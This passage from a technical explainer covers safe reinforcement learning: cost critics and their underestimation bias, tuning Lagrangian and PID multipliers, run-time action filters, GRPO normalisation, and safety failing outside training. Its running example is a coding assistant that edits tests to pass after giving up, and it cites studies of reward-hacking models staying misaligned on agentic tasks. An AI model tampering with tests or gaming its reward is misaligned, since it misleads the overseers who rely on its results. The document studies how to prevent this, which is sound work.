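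SafeDPO learns only from recorded pairs, so it gets no signal about unsafe answers that the model might produce later. If every recorded answer to a prompt is unsafe, SafeDPO discards all the pairs for that prompt and learns nothing from it. It also does not let a designer set a limit above zero. In the bold and cautious example, a designer who labelled the bold response unsafe would always get the cautious one, giving up 3 points of reward that a limit of 5 would have allowed.

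## Estimating safety with a separate critic

Training with a separate cost critic depends on how accurately the critic predicts costs. If its predictions are too low, a policy can appear to meet its safety limit while breaking it.

### Training and combining the critics

After each action, the software records the cost $c$ and the next state $s'$. It then moves the cost critic's prediction $Q_c(s,a)$ towards the target

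$$c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy would take next. The reward critic learns from rewards in the same way.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained robots on tasks that ended at the first violation, with a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the critic's prediction is therefore the probability of a future violation. They gave this critic its own discount factor. A higher value provided more information about distant violations, but too high a value made safe and unsafe positions harder to tell apart.

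The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives the same formula as Safe RLHF for combining the reward and cost advantages, $(A_r-\lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.

The scale of $\lambda$ varies between implementations. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derive a version that weights $A_c$ by $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, setting $\lambda=0.01$ in their version has the same effect as setting $\lambda=1$ in $A_r-\lambda A_c$.

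### When the penalty weight changes

Suppose the coding assistant can keep working on a bug or give up, and it always edits the tests after giving up. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.4 and no cost. Giving up has an expected reward of 1 and an expected cost of 1. The multiplier has just risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Critic | Value of continuing | Value of giving up |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, trained on $r-0.5c$ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
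| Two critics, combined at λ = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The single critic still rates giving up above continuing, because its prediction includes the old weight. If each round of training closes a tenth of the gap to the new target, the critic needs four rounds to rate continuing higher, and the multiplier may have changed again by then. With two critics, the software applies the new weight to the existing predictions immediately.

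Right after $\lambda$ changes, the single critic's error equals the change in $\lambda$ times the expected future cost, so it is largest where harm is most likely. This error matters less when training uses the measured full return of each attempt and the critic is only a baseline, because an outdated baseline adds noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged. Separate critics also go out of date when the policy changes. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic, but its normalisation complicates the choice of weight.

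Predicting reward and cost separately also makes it easier to check the cost against a limit. At $\lambda=0.5$, a combined value of 0.5 could mean a reward of 0.5 with no cost, or a reward of 1 with a cost of 1.

Thananjeyan and colleagues came close to testing one critic against two. One of their baselines subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward and had no safety critic. Another used a separate safety critic and an adaptive multiplier. They included the simple penalty for what they called its "surprising efficacy and simplicity". But its weight stayed constant during training, so that baseline's critic didn't have the problem shown in the table. The method with the safety critic also received recorded examples of violations. The comparison therefore can't show how much a second critic helps when the weight changes.

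### How a policy can appear to meet its limit

A reward critic whose estimates are all off by the same constant still ranks actions correctly. A cost critic needs to be more accurate if its prediction sets the multiplier, because training compares that prediction with a fixed limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a slight error can push the multiplier the wrong way.

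Suppose the designer allows tampering in at most 3% of attempts. The assistant can approach a bug in two ways, each of which leads to tampering 4% of the time. The critic's estimate for each approach is independently 3 percentage points too high or too low, with equal probability, so its errors average zero. But training to reduce predicted tampering makes the assistant choose the approach with the lower estimate. That estimate is 1% in three cases out of four and 7% in the fourth, for an average of 2.5%, which is under the limit even though the true rate is 4%.

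The policy therefore appears to be within its limit when it actually exceeds it by a third. With the step size of 5 from the earlier training round, the multiplier falls by 0.025 per round when it should rise by 0.05. Starting from 0.8, it reaches the break-even weight of 0.6 after eight rounds, and below that weight training encourages tampering. If the bias stays at 1.5 points, the multiplier stops changing only when the true tampering rate is 4.5%.

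More choices make the bias worse. With ten equally risky approaches, the lowest estimate averages about 1%. The error can also spread, because a low prediction for one state becomes part of the target for earlier states.

One remedy is to update the multiplier from measured cost, as SafePO does using the latest episodes. Then, if the critic underestimates the cost of every action by the same amount, the error does no harm because it cancels out of the advantage. If the critic underestimates some actions more than others, it still steers the policy towards the actions whose cost it underestimates most.

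### Underestimated cost in experiments

The problem is especially severe in *off-policy* training, which reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. This requires fewer new attempts, but the critic has to estimate the cost of actions that the old data may barely cover. Wu and colleagues compared the critic's predictions in an off-policy Lagrangian method with the average cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit.

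Training on fresh data from the current policy does not remove the bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) checked two methods that train this way against the true cost, estimated from 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost across several simulated robot tasks.

A common correction is to train several cost critics from different starting weights and use their mean plus $k$ standard deviations as the cost estimate, so that disagreement between the critics counts as extra risk. When Wu and colleagues set $k$ to zero, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the policy never settled within its limit. A large $k$ lowered cost but could also reduce reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of bound when training on recorded data, even though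 it rules out some policies that would have been safe.

Wu and colleagues also tested their full method on an advertising platform, where the policy had to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, their method brought in 226 normalised units of payments with a 17.3% violation rate, compared with 96 units and a 19.5% violation rate for the best of four alternatives. The constraint was financial, and the method also changed how the multiplier worked, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety critics.

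Taking the higher of two critics' estimates is a correction that requires less computation. In the tampering example with ten approaches, it would raise the average estimate only from about 1% to 1.3%, even if the critics made independent errors. Gao and colleagues found that this method reduced the bias without eliminating it, and they attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks.

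Their own method stores unsafe states that the policy has visited, adds a cost to states that resemble them, and adjusts this cost using the critic's measured error. It led to significantly fewer violations than existing methods, with similar or better returns. Raising every prediction by a constant performed worse than targeting the states where the critic is wrong, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

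*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, a method that trains critics to predict a range of possible future costs. It discards the lowest cost predictions and the highest reward predictions, and limits predicted cost during exploration. In simulated driving, a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. The table combines results from three scenarios, with 2,000 test episodes in each. The last column gives the total number of collisions and departures from the road during training, excluding the first 5,120 steps.

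| Method | Episodes with a collision | Episodes that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID, trained on fresh data | 11.8% | 0% | 14,179 |
| SACLag | 4.7% | Under 0.1% | 5,290 |
| CAL, Wu and colleagues' method | 4.1% | 0.3% | 3,958 |
| TQC-ORAC | 2.4% | 16.4% | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 2.2% | 0.1% | 4,582 |

TQC-ORAC and COX-Q used the same type of critic but explored differently. Both had about half CAL's collision rate, but TQC-ORAC failed to finish 887 of its 2,000 overtaking episodes, which partly explains its safety there. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training. Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

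Even COX-Q far exceeded the limit. Its 2.2% collision rate, at a cost of 10 per collision, gives an average cost of 0.22 per episode before discounting, which is 22 times the limit.

In separate navigation tasks where costs were rare, Li and colleagues found that COX-Q's critic underestimated cost early in training, and the policy exceeded its cost limit. The bias later approached zero. They concluded that the main obstacle in such tasks was estimating the cost, not controlling exploration. Any safety critic that has to predict rare harm may have the same problem.

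All of these experiments took the cost from a simulator or business records. When training a language model, the cost often comes from a learned model of harm, as in Safe RLHF, so the critic's estimates contain that model's errors as well as the critic's own.

### Blocking actions at run time

A designer can also use a safety critic as a filter while the policy runs. The filter blocks or replaces any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. This can prevent harm without changing the policy itself.

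Recovery RL trains one policy to complete the task and another to reduce risk. When the critic predicts too much risk from the task policy's proposed action, the recovery policy acts instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared this with several methods that used the same critic to train a single policy. Recovery RL's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method across six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a physical robot. The task policy was tested together with the critic and recovery policy, so these results do not show how it would behave alone.

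The task policy also has to learn from its proposed actions that were replaced, so Recovery RL records the outcome of each replacement as if the proposed action had produced it. The researchers write that without this relabelling, the policy "may continue to propose the same unsafe actions", and in their test it rarely completed the task. However, the policy still doesn't learn what the unsafe action would have done, because the recorded outcome comes from the replacement.

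Suppose a filter catches every attempt to edit the tests and makes the coding assistant continue an honest repair. Proposing an edit then gets an average reward of 0.4, the same as honest work. The average gradient between the two is zero, so training doesn't make the assistant propose edits less often. If someone removes the filter, the assistant will tamper with the tests as often as it proposed to before.

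An imperfect filter can make this worse. If it misses one edit in ten, proposing an edit earns

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.4=0.46,$$

which is more than honest work, so training makes the proposals more common. A penalty of more than 0.067 for each blocked proposal would reverse this. The designer should also count the proposals, because a count of completed edits would hide the change.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used one critic both to supply the cost advantage for training and to check each action before the robot took it. If the predicted risk was too high, the software sampled another action, up to 100 times. To make the critic's estimates more conservative, they added a loss term that raised its cost predictions for the current policy's actions relative to those for recorded actions. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies a similar idea to recorded data by training the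 critic to predict at least a minimum cost for unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

Across five simulated tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. Because the critic both shaped the policy updates and filtered the actions, the result doesn't show how much safer the policy itself became. Failures still occurred when the limit was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes.

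*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a critic in two separate ways. In reinforcement learning, the critic constrained the policy's updates. In a food-preparation task, it filtered the actions proposed by a robot policy that had learned by imitation, choosing those that were sufficiently safe. The filter left that policy's parameters unchanged, so any gain in safety depended on keeping the filter in use.

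Their critic also addresses a problem with long tasks. A robot with a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, and over an unlimited period its chance approaches zero from every starting state. Predicting that eventual probability is therefore no help in distinguishing safer states from riskier ones. Jang and colleagues instead estimate how quickly the probability falls and how safe each state is relative to the others.

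Even when the critic's predictions are accurate, the filter needs a safe action to switch to. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it. They suggest that the critic's warning could also prompt a human supervisor to intervene.

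## Tuning the penalty weight

The penalty weight needed to meet a limit changes as the policy learns, and an adaptive multiplier follows it with a delay. The weight can be too low for long stretches of training, so the policy exceeds its limit, or too high, so the policy gives up reward for more safety than the designer asked for. GRPO's normalisation can also change how strongly a given weight acts.

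### Why an adaptive multiplier overshoots

Each round of training adds $\eta(\hat C-d)$ to the multiplier. Leaving aside the floor at zero, the rounds add up to

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_0+\eta\sum_{\tau<t}\left(\hat C_\tau-d\right).$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier is therefore a running total of past violations. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The policy is now safe, but the penalty is at its strongest, so further training pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, and by that point it is too low to stop the next violation.

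In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recorded these cycles in a simulated four-legged robot. The multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They recognised this as typical of badly tuned *integral control*, in which a controller responds to accumulated error.

Tight limits make the problem worse, because the cost can rise much further above the limit than it can fall below it. With the limit of 2% and step size of 5 from the earlier training round, if the coding assistant tampers in half its attempts for ten rounds, the multiplier rises by 2.4 per round, from 0 to 24. Even if the assistant never tampers again, the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per round and takes 234 rounds to return to the break-even weight of 0.6.

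*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes the same rapid build-up when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the running total with a weighted average, in which old violations gradually count for less. But the average also shrinks toward zero once the policy meets the limit. If the multiplier is 10 times the average violation, it stays at 0.6 only if the assistant keeps tampering in 8% of attempts, 6 percentage points above the limit.

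Zhang and colleagues instead begin with a loose limit and tighten it. When the cost starts at $C_0$ and is not yet changing, their schedule sets the limit after $t$ rounds to

$$d_t=d+(C_0-d)(1+\kappa t)e^{-\kappa t},$$

where $\kappa$ controls the speed. With 50% tampering at the start, a final limit of 2% and $\kappa=0.1$, the limit is 21% after 20 rounds and 4% after 50. The multiplier never has to respond to the full gap at once. Their complete method, which also estimates outside disturbances to the cost, reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% on simulated tasks, but that is a best case and the schedule was only part of the method. The schedule also tolerates unsafe behaviour early on. That is easier to accept for a coding assistant in a sandbox than for a physical robot.

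### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier, borrowed from the PID controllers (proportional, integral, derivative) that engineers use in thermostats and motors. With $\Delta_k=\hat C_k-d$ for the violation in round $k$, the update is

$$I_k=\max(0,\ I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\ \hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1})\right).$$

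The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, responds to a rising cost, even below the limit, and is zero when the cost falls. The integral term is the old running total. It is still necessary because the other two terms are zero when the cost is steady at the limit, and the policy usually still needs a penalty to stay there.

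The table shows both versions responding to one burst of tampering. The limit is 2%, $K_I=5$, and the integral term starts at 0.5. The PID version also has $K_P=K_D=10$.

| Round | Tampering rate | Integral only | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 3% | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 2% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
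| 8 | 0% | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The PID multiplier passes the break-even weight of 0.6 one round before the integral-only multiplier does, and it peaks when the tampering peaks. The integral-only multiplier peaks three rounds later, when the tampering has nearly stopped. In real training, the quicker response would also change the tampering rates, which are fixed in the table.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, where simulated robots travel to goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. Raising $K_I$ made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. A proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 damped the oscillations without that loss of reward. Adding the proportional term also reduced total violations over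 training for any $K_I$ below about 0.1, in all four environments where they made the comparison. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks. These were the best results on the benchmark in 2020.

They also tried to make one set of gains work at different reward scales. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the correct multiplier also becomes 10 times larger, so the old gains are too small. They scaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 gives both equal influence. Training then followed nearly the same course with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

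### Whether PID control helps

Later comparisons are much less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reported no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared many methods on nine simulated tasks with five random seeds each. These are some of their results for the two multiplier updates, with the cost limit at 25:

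| Task | Ordinary multiplier: return (cost) | PID: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Point robot, goal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| Point robot, buttons | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Car, goal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |

PID control did far better on two of the running tasks and far worse on navigation. Zhang and colleagues call PID gains fragile because a setting that works on one task rarely transfers to another.

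The new method in *CSPO* adds a correction to the multiplier only while the cost is above the limit. The correction is divided by the squared length of the cost gradient, so it is smaller where the gradient is steep and a small step changes the cost a lot. The method had the best return within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah its return was 2,008, well below PID's.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) reports the largest comparison. The team used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, four involving navigation and four involving running under a speed limit. They first trained policies with 25 fixed weights, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Then, for two cost limits per task, they compared the best of these weights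 with an ordinary adaptive multiplier and a PID multiplier. They used ten seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 runs.

That gives 16 combinations of task and limit. No method met the limit on average in one of them, and the other 15 divided as follows:

| Method | Highest return within the limit | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary adaptive multiplier | 7 | 4 |
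| PID multiplier | 6 | 7 |

PID control did not help consistently. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, its return was 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary multiplier, but its cost was 27.5. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains thousands of times larger, so the result is weak evidence against PID control with a strong proportional term.

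The fixed weights also missed the cost targets for which the sweep had selected them. On a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, the weight chosen for a cost of 25 gave 4.8. On Ant, the weight chosen for 400 gave 506, with a standard deviation of 296 between seeds. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations partly to the smoothing they applied to the sweep. The spread between seeds shows that the same weight can produce very different policies.

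The effect of tightening a limit on reward also depends on the limit's value. In the circling task, tightening the limit from 150 to 20 reduces the robot's reward only a little, but below about 20 each further reduction lowers it substantially. For Hopper, tightening the limit lowers reward more when the limit is below about 25 or above about 300 than when it is between them. The best-performing update often changed with the limit on the same task, so comparing updates at a single limit can be misleading.

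### Multipliers that vary by state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, but the weight needed to favour honest work differs between easy and hard bugs. A *multiplier network* takes the state as input and outputs a weight for that state. The constraint then requires expected future cost to stay below the limit from every starting state, not just on average.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes a planner for self-driving cars that also uses the penalty weight its network outputs as a warning signal. A weight of zero means the constraint isn't affecting the policy in that state, and the planner treats any weight above a chosen threshold as infinite.

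Overshoot is worse with a network. Raising the weight in one dangerous state also raises it in similar states that may be safe. And once the policy stops visiting a hazard, training on other states can erase the weight that kept the policy away. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, address this in two ways. They add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. They also replace the usual gradient step on the network with a regression. For each state $x$ with violation $F(x)$, the software computes a target

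$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\right)$$

and trains the network to predict it, where $\rho$ is the weight on the squared penalty. This moves the network's output by the intended amount, whereas a gradient step on its parameters can move the output by too much or too little.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost. The single multiplier and the older multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control reduced the swings but often lowered return. Restoring the gradient step while keeping the squared penalty increased the oscillations, so the regression contributed to the stability.

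The convergence proof assumes that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and that the network can represent any multiplier function exactly. These experiments can't meet those conditions. The researchers relaxed the per-state limit from 0 to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. All the tests used simulated robots, whose states are short lists of positions and speeds. A language model's state is all the text so far, which would make it much harder to decide which states should share a weight.

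### When GRPO rescales the weights

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When training uses both a reward $R$ and a cost $C$, the software can combine them before normalising or normalise each one first. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order determines how the multiplier behaves.

Let $S=\lambda_R R-\lambda_C C$ be the combined score, and write $\sigma$ for a standard deviation within the group. Mixing first gives the advantage

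$$\frac{S-\text{mean}(S)}{\sigma_S}=\frac{\lambda_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}Z_R-\frac{\lambda_C\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}Z_C,$$

where $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ are the reward and cost after each has been normalised separately. The fractions are the *effective weights*. They depend on how much the reward and cost happen to vary in that group.

Consider a group of eight responses. Four earn a reward of 1, and one of those four also has a safety cost of 1. Both weights are 0.5. The calculation has three steps:

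1. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The costs average 1/8, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/8\times7/8}=0.331$.
2. The covariance of reward and cost is $1/8-1/2\times1/8=0.0625$. The standard deviation of the combined score is therefore $0.5\sqrt{0.25+0.109-2\times0.0625}=0.242$.
3. The effective weights are $0.5\times0.5/0.242=1.03$ for the reward and $0.5\times0.331/0.242=0.68$ for the cost.

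The designer set the weights equal, but the reward now counts half as much again as the cost. The order also changes the advantages:

| Response | Mix, then normalise | Normalise, then mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, no violation (three) | +1.29 | +0.69 |
| Rewarded, with a violation (one) | −0.77 | −0.82 |
| Unrewarded, no violation (four) | −0.77 | −0.31 |

Mixing the rewards first gives the violation and the harmless failures the same advantage, because both have a combined score of zero. *GDPO* (2026), a method for training on several rewards at once, calls this merging of different outcomes information loss. It normalises each reward separately, which prevented a training collapse that occurred with ordinary GRPO on a mathematics task.

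Mixing first divides both terms by the same number, so within a single group the update still points in the direction of the original Lagrangian, even if the effective weights are unequal. The problem arises when groups are combined. If all eight responses earn the same reward and one violates the limit, then $\sigma_S=\lambda_C\sigma_C$ and the effective cost weight is exactly 1, whether the designer set it to 0.01 or 0.9. Likewise, in a group with no violations, the effective reward weight is 1 however small the reward's own weight is, so the multiplier has no influence in either kind of group.

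Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise before applying the multipliers, which they note does not exactly preserve the original objective. In the tampering example, a single violation in a group of eight has a normalised cost of 2.65, but if there are four violations, each has a normalised cost of 1. The penalty for a violation therefore grows as violations become rarer. The earlier break-even cost weight of 0.6 applied to raw rewards and costs, so it no longer holds. For large groups and a reward weight of 1, the break-even weight is now about 0.65 when the assistant tampers half the time and about 0.12 when it tampers 1% of the time. Training with a fixed weight of 0.3 would reduce tampering if it were already rare but increase it if it were common.

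Separate normalisation leaves another distortion when signals overlap. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other. With weights $w$ and correlations $\rho_{jk}$, the covariance between the total advantage and signal $k$ is

$$w_k+\sum_{j\ne k}w_j\rho_{jk}.$$

If a designer uses two tampering checks, each weighted 0.25, and their results have a correlation of 0.9, each check has a covariance of 0.475 with their combined total. Adding a second, nearly identical check therefore almost doubles the penalty.

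### Gridworld, driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a 10-by-10 grid with lava on 20% of the squares. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding the lava and keeping its battery above 10%. The limit was 1% for each kind of violation. Training ran for 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, with five seeds.

Mixing first drove both kinds of violation almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first let the violation rates rise towards the limits and made learning more stable. In a separate test with fixed weights, mixing first produced almost the fewest possible lava visits at a lava weight of just 0.01. With normalising first, the visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. This is probably because the goal reward is sparse, so in many groups every attempt earns the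 same goal reward. According to the effective-weight formula, mixing first then applies the lava penalty at full strength.

The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The adaptive methods had a target of 99% compliance with each of three rules: no at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene where the model breaks a hard rule. The first three columns of results come from real scenes, and the last from synthetic scenes in which the car starts off course.

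| Method | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Score | Score, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, mix first | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalise first | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Adaptive, mix first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adaptive, normalise first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
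| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising before mixing did better under both fixed and adaptive weights. When the software mixed first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target and the model kept increasing its progress along the route. In the gridworld, mixing first made the agent too cautious, so a designer can't assume that errors from mixing first will be on the safe side.

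PPO-Lagrangian, which uses learned critics instead of group averages, had the fewest collisions and the best score on synthetic scenes. Its at-fault collision rate on real scenes was 1.4%, compared with 4.3% for the best GRPO version. Someone who cares mainly about collisions might find a critic worth training.

The third experiment measured task accuracy, not safety. Models solved grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and earned reward for short answers, subject to minimum rates of correctness and proper formatting. These are the shares of correct answers on the test set:

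| Model size | Minimum set in training | Mix first | Normalise first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

All of the models met their minimum for correctness on the training problems, but none did on the test problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained by mixing first traded correctness for shorter answers, which averaged 120 tokens, compared with 257 under separate normalisation. A designer who set a minimum for harmlessness instead of correctness could see a similar shortfall on new prompts.

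### A tuning procedure

The weight is easier to tune once everything that changes its meaning is fixed. This order of work follows from the experiments above:

1. Settle the cost measure, the reward scale, the order of normalisation and the KL term. A misplaced KL estimator can make training collapse by itself, and no penalty weight will repair that.
2. Train short runs with fixed weights, including zero, spaced by equal ratios. Spoor and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 10 is a reasonable start if reward and cost have similar influence at a weight of 1. Five to seven values will usually show where to look more closely.
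3. Plot return against measured cost, with one point per run. A steep section of the curve shows where a tighter limit would be expensive, and a flat section shows where extra safety is cheap. If the points jump from one side of the limit to the other, as between the bold and cautious policies, no fixed weight in the sweep will hold the policy at the limit.
4. If a fixed weight meets the limit reliably, keep it. Otherwise start an adaptive multiplier near the best fixed weight. The documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, warns that a high starting value or learning rate can reduce reward, while low ones can permit violations.
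5. If the cost oscillates, add a proportional term before a derivative one. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that a large derivative gain makes the multiplier too sensitive to noise, and a large proportional gain can itself cause oscillation.
6. Repeat the chosen setting with several seeds, and judge it by the spread of costs as well as the average.

During each run, the designer should log the multiplier, the effective weights and the violation rate. For GRPO, logging the share of groups in which the cost varies also helps. If 2% of responses violate the limit, only about 15% of groups of eight contain a violation, and the cost has no effect on the advantages in the other groups. Belouadah and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of training rounds above the limit after the first 30% of the run, and the average number of rounds the policy takes to recover from a violation.

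Small batches give an uncertain estimate of the violation rate. With a true rate of 2%, a batch of 200 attempts contains four violations on average, but two or six are also common. At a step size of 5, this noise moves the multiplier by about 0.05 in a typical round. Averaging over 2,000 attempts reduces the standard error to about 0.3 percentage points but makes the multiplier slower to respond.

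Seeds matter because many runs can exceed the limit even when the average is within it. In one of Spoor and colleagues' settings, PID control had an average cost of 23.4 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If the costs follow a bell curve, about 40% of runs exceed the limit. To keep 90% of runs within it, the designer would have to aim for an average of about 16.5.

The logged curves help to identify what has gone wrong:

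| Pattern in the curves | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost swings around the limit, and the multiplier peaks as the cost returns to it | Overshoot | Add a proportional term |
| Cost is steady, but the multiplier jumps between extremes and return is low | Multiplier learning rate too high | Lower the learning rate |
| Cost stays far below the limit while the multiplier is high and falling slowly | Excessive caution after early violations | Tighten the limit gradually from the start |
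| Cost stays near zero although the multiplier is small | Excessive caution caused by normalisation | Normalise reward and cost separately |
| Cost stays above the limit while the multiplier keeps rising | A limit the policy cannot meet, or a faulty cost measure | Inspect flagged samples, then loosen the limit |
| Return and cost drop together and do not recover | Collapse | Return to an earlier checkpoint and cap the weight |

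A designer can detect a collapse by running a fixed set of harmless tasks at every checkpoint and checking whether the rate of correct answers has fallen below half the original model's, the threshold used by Wong and colleagues. The cost curve alone will not show a collapse.

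## Testing the behaviour outside the training conditions

A safety penalty can apply only to situations that come up during training. Two policies that behave identically in those situations incur the same penalty, even if one of them is unsafe everywhere else. This is true whether the designer adds the penalty to the loss, adds it to the reward, turns it into a constraint, or estimates it with a critic.

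### Different rules with the same penalty

Suppose every repository in the coding assistant's training keeps its tests in a folder called "tests". The assistant could learn never to edit a test, or never to edit anything in that folder. Both rules have a cost of zero in every training session, so a reward penalty subtracts nothing, a multiplier falls, and an accurate cost critic predicts zero. But in a repository that keeps its tests beside the source code, an assistant that learned the second rule could still tamper with them.

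Every placement relies on some average over the situations in training,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_{\text{train}}}\left[g(\pi,s)\right],$$

where $g$ is the penalty the policy incurs in situation $s$. Changing what the policy does in a situation that never occurs under $P_{\text{train}}$ leaves this average unchanged. Rare situations get little more protection. If one kind of repository makes up 1% of training sessions, the assistant can tamper in all of them and still meet a limit of 2%. If customers use that kind of repository in 30% of their sessions, the assistant will tamper in at least 30%.

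Whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward can still influence which rule the policy learns. A loss term on chosen data, like InstructGPT's pretraining term, also widens the range of situations covered in training, but it doesn't cover all of them.

A policy that was safe in training can become unsafe when it meets new inputs, when it goes through later training that lacks the penalty, or when its environment changes so that the same actions have different consequences. Researchers have tested all three cases, but none of the experiments below compared violations outside training between a model with a safety signal in its loss and a model with the same signal in its reward. The chess test by Fel and colleagues compared different probe-based rewards, and the comparison of KL placements by Shah and colleagues measured accuracy.

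### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

Developers often train for safety on chat prompts, although the finished model may also run commands and call tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to reward hack and gave them safety training by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which puts the safety signal in the reward. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misaligned behaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, which resembled the safety training prompts, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model takes a series of actions.

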